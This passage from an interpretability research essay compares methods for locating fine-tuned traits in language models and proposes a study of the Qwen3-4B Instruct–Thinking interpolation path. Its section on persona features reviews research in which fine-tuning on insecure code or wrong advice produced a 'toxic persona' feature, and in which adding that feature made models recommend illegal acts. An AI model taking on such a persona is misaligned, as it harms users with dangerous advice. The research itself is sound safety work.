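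Much of the effect came from a few tokens that are the same in every training example, such as the last one before the answer. This fits the selection hypothesis, since the original weights wrote those answers. It also shows that a trait can be located fairly precisely among the tokens even if it has no precise location in the weights. The models relied less on the store after full fine-tuning or training at higher learning rates, so the pattern may be partly a result of using LoRA at lower learning rates.

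A swap's result can depend on what surrounds it. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, splits a base model and its fine-tuned version into early and late layers and runs all four combinations. Let Y be the score of the fine-tuned model's preferred token minus the score of the base model's. The late layers have one effect on the base model's early state and another on the fine-tuned model's:

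Δ_base = Y(base early, tuned late) − Y(base early, base late)

Δ_tuned = Y(tuned early, tuned late) − Y(tuned early, base late)

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned late layers had an average effect of 0.76 on the base model's state (Δ_base) and 2.44 on the tuned model's state (Δ_tuned), so most of their effect depended on the tuned early layers. In OpenMath2, a mathematics model, the late layers had a similar effect on both states for mathematics prompts, 3.43 on the base model's and 3.28 on OpenMath2's own. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned models would see a large late-layer effect in both cases and miss this difference.

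Intermediate models help with this because small steps make the interaction small compared with the separate effects, as in the two-layer example. The interaction is still present, but it appears as a gradual change in the late layers' effect from one step to the next.

Researchers can also isolate a change without understanding it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested an interpretable candidate, a set of planes in which the model's states form regular cycles. Copying the fine-tuned model's positions in those planes into the base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a low-dimensional part of the whole difference raised it to 73.0%, and 16 directions were enough to recover about 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The comparison found directions that carry the improvement, but nobody knew what they represented.

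### Persona features in GPT-4o

The best-developed example of comparing endpoints concerns emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They already had a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations as it processed part of its pretraining text.

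The researchers first ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most after fine-tuning. They then added each feature's direction to the original model, at a strength that left no more than 10% of responses incoherent, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Finally, the researchers read the texts on which each of the ten features was most active.

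The strongest feature responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that ask a model to play one, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm. Among the models they examined, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

Picking ten features out of a thousand by their effect makes strong effects likely, but the same features worked in several misaligned models, and each worked in both directions. They don't all produce the same trait. The toxic persona led to more recommendations of illegal acts without more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. Wang and colleagues say that understanding how these features interact may require tracing the model's circuits, the chains of computation that connect its parts. The comparison showed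 what represents the persona, but much less about how later layers turn it into harmful text.

The result also holds in smaller models. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* found villain and gaslighting features in Llama and Qwen models with seven or eight billion weights. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by adding a single feature. Ranking features by how much they rise misses those that fall, so OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that fell most. The one with the largest fall seems to represent the helpful assistant.

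Wang and colleagues found all of this by comparing endpoints, without using an abrupt change. Their conditions were favourable because they knew which behaviour to look for, it was easy to detect, and the fine-tuning was short. Intermediate models are not necessary for a trait like this.

### What intermediate models would add

In an experiment that resembles a path, Wang and colleagues trained a series of models on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples were incorrect, although the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect examples for health advice and 75% for code.

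This shows that a series can reveal the order in which things change. It also creates a problem for the second premise. If the same happens along an interpolation path, the feature will have risen well before the behaviour jumps. The feature would then be active in the models on both sides of the jump, and comparing them might reveal only what triggered the jump. Following each feature over the whole path would be safer than comparing two neighbouring models.

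Mixtures would also allow a quantitative test of a candidate feature. Suppose the log-odds of a trait rise by 46 per unit of λ, about the rate for the thinking marker on AIME'25, and suppressing the feature lowers them by 2.3. The switching point should then move up by 2.3/46, or 0.05. Finding that suppressing the feature moves the switching point by the predicted amount on many prompts would be better evidence than a single rise or fall at an endpoint.

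The interpolation path has to start from a model without the trait. According to *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, mixtures of models misaligned by different narrow tasks stay harmful throughout, so a path between such models has no abrupt change to study.

### Models that nobody trained

One objection to the fourth premise is that training never produced or tested the mixtures. A mixture may behave in ways that no trained model does, and an abrupt change in the trait may come from the mixing itself.

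The thinking marker may be an example. The Instruct endpoint has no reasoning block, and the Thinking endpoint closes its block correctly, so mixing the two may have caused the wrong closing token seen at λ = 0.4. Comparing models on either side of the jump could then show how the model picks a closing token but explain little about why it deliberates.

Some evidence suggests that intermediate models can behave normally. When Gröger and colleagues interpolated between two vectors for the same language, the behaviour stayed strong even when one vector came from the model's own prompted answers and the other from outside translations. But the experiment didn't mix weights, and both vectors already produced the trait, so it doesn't show what happens along a path where the trait appears.

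Cross-task linearity, the finding that a mixture's features are roughly a mixture of the endpoints' features, gives a more general reply to the objection. If it holds, the mixtures contain little that the endpoints lack, so they are safe to study, but comparing the endpoints would reveal most of the same things. The objection applies in full if cross-task linearity fails, because the mixtures may then contain something new.

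The most convincing reply is to test the fourth premise. Researchers can use the mixtures to find a candidate mechanism and then remove it from the trained endpoint. If the trait disappears there and little else changes, it doesn't matter that nobody trained the mixtures. Activation swaps need the same check because, as Zhou acknowledges, they also create combinations that never occur in use.

Even if a mechanism passes this test at one endpoint, other models with the trait may work differently. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* found that the training method can determine whether a model uses its persona direction, so a mechanism found on a path to a LoRA model may be absent from a fully fine-tuned one.

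### A proposed study of the Instruct–Thinking path

The path between Qwen3-4B Instruct and Thinking is a good place to test the whole argument because both models are public and the jump is large. The design below is a proposal.

The first step is to measure the trait without sampling. The researchers could take 200 deliberations generated by the λ = 0.5 mixture, cut each one just before its closing token, and run the same texts through mixtures from λ = 0.40 to 0.60 in steps of 0.01. Measuring the log-odds of the correct closing token at each cut would take 21 × 200 = 4,200 passes and give a switching point for each text. To study deliberation separately from the marker, they would also need a measure at the start of the response, such as the first point where the two endpoint models assign the highest probability to different tokens.

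The next step is to choose a pair of models on either side of the jump. If the log-odds rise steadily, the models at λ = 0.44 and 0.54 should have marker rates of about 8% and 90% on AIME'25. The models at λ = 0.24 and 0.34 can serve as a control, because they differ by exactly the same weight change but the marker is almost absent from both. An internal difference that appears equally in both pairs can't be specific to the jump.

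Replacing one layer of the λ = 0.44 model with the same layer from the λ = 0.54 model, for each layer in turn, gives 36 hybrids and narrows the search by layer. The hybrids' separate effects on the log-odds should add up to roughly the whole change. If they don't, the step in λ is too large. The layers with the biggest effects are candidates for activation swaps and for comparison with a sparse autoencoder, using the early states of both models, as in Zhou's four combinations.

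Every effect also needs to be compared with the effect of a random change. This means adding to the λ = 0.44 model a random change with the same norm as the real one in each matrix, and measuring how far the log-odds move. If the search ends with a few directions, the comparison should use the same number of random directions. Nadaf calls this control mandatory in similar work.

The second training seed is the most demanding part, since Alibaba released only one Thinking model of this kind. Researchers would have to fine-tune the Instruct model on reasoning examples twice, with different seeds, and repeat the search on both paths. Zhou's results suggest that this is worth doing, because they varied widely between seeds. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B to follow unfamiliar codes and measured how much more the late layers depended on the early ones than after training on familiar instructions. The extra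 dependence was 3.1, 9.5 and 4.1 for the three seeds.

The mixture of outputs defined in *BUMP* is another control, and it needs no new models. It runs both endpoints on the same text and averages their token scores with shares λ and 1 − λ. If this average switches at the same λ as the mixture of weights, the endpoints' scores are enough to explain where the switch occurs.

These results would count against the argument:

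| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The pair at the jump and the control pair show the same internal differences | The jump is no better a place to look than the rest of the path |
| The mixture of outputs has the same switching points | The location of the jump says nothing new about the internals |
| The layers found at the jump have no effect on the marker in the Thinking model | The mixtures use a different mechanism from the trained endpoint |
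| The second seed leads to different layers | The mechanism belongs to one training run rather than to the trait |

The first result seems quite likely for the marker, because its log-odds rose roughly steadily between λ = 0.4 and 0.6. The study could still find the layers involved, but the jump would have contributed little to finding them.

A trait may also have no single mechanism. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to suppress the most active features in a seven-billion-weight DeepSeek reasoning model. Answer formatting broke down along with the reasoning, and the model often compensated with longer but less informative text. The paper concludes that long reasoning depends on many coordinated features rather than on a separate module.

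### Following checkpoints through training

Developmental interpretability looks for abrupt changes across training checkpoints rather than across mixtures of models. It tries to identify stages of learning and match them to the mechanisms that form in each. Training produced every checkpoint, so the objection to untrained mixtures doesn't apply.

Some stages of training recur reliably across models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that models first learn to predict words largely by how common they are, then rely more on the few words before them. This is much broader evidence than a jump between one pair of released models. But these stages concern prediction in general, and a trait might involve a far smaller change that is harder to detect.

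One tool for detecting stages, the local learning coefficient from singular learning theory, measures how tightly the data constrain a trained model. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) defines it through the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, that volume shrinks like ε raised to the power of the coefficient.

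For example, if a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings whose loss is below ε form a circle with area πε, so the coefficient is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight doesn't affect it, and the area shrinks in proportion to the square root of ε, so the coefficient is ½. A change in the coefficient during training can mark a new stage even when the loss curve looks smooth.

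Researchers have used this measure to mark stages in small transformers, but the same paper lists obstacles to using it on large ones. No pretrained language model has an independently identified mechanism to check the measure against. Estimates near a trained network also depend largely on how steeply the loss rises in each direction, so researchers have to show that the theory adds something beyond this steepness. The measure would also be awkward to use on mixtures, because its definition assumes a minimum of the loss, and a point halfway between two models generally isn't one.

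Susceptibility, a related measure, describes how a component such as an attention head responds to small changes in the data. According to *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), researchers have used it to trace how the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns in text, developed during the training of a model with three million weights. However, the paper says that the evidence so far concerns very small language models.

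One disadvantage of checkpoints is that the model may have learned many unrelated things between them, each changing the weights in a different direction. Interpolation avoids this because any two mixtures differ along the same direction, which makes the control pair in the proposed study possible.

### Splitting one model's weights into parts

Parameter decomposition needs only one trained model. It tries to write the weights as a sum of parts, each doing one small job, such that any given input needs only a few of them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each matrix into pieces of the simplest kind:

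W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

This resembles the singular value decomposition, but there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and training chooses the pieces by their effect on the model's output. For each input, the method estimates which pieces matter. The output should stay almost unchanged when any combination of the others is partly or wholly removed.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the first version of the method, used parts that were each as large as the whole network, which takes too much memory for big models. Stochastic parameter decomposition introduced the smaller pieces and tested them by removing random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues' version searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage, so it is more likely to detect pieces that only seem unnecessary.

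They applied it to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Many of the pieces had understandable roles, including some spread over several attention heads. As a demonstration, they manually rewrote the part of the model involved in predicting emotions. An edit based on knowing what a piece does is stronger evidence of a mechanism than one found by trying many edits and keeping the best.

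For traits, one could compare the pieces a model needs when it shows the behaviour with those it needs when it doesn't. This wouldn't require an abrupt change, and it would give an answer about weights instead of internal states. Removing pieces creates models that nobody trained, so the objection to mixtures applies here too, and the search for damaging combinations is a direct attempt to meet it. The main obstacle is size, since the decomposed model is about a sixtieth as large as Qwen3-4B. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that the method assumes a real network has such separate mechanisms.
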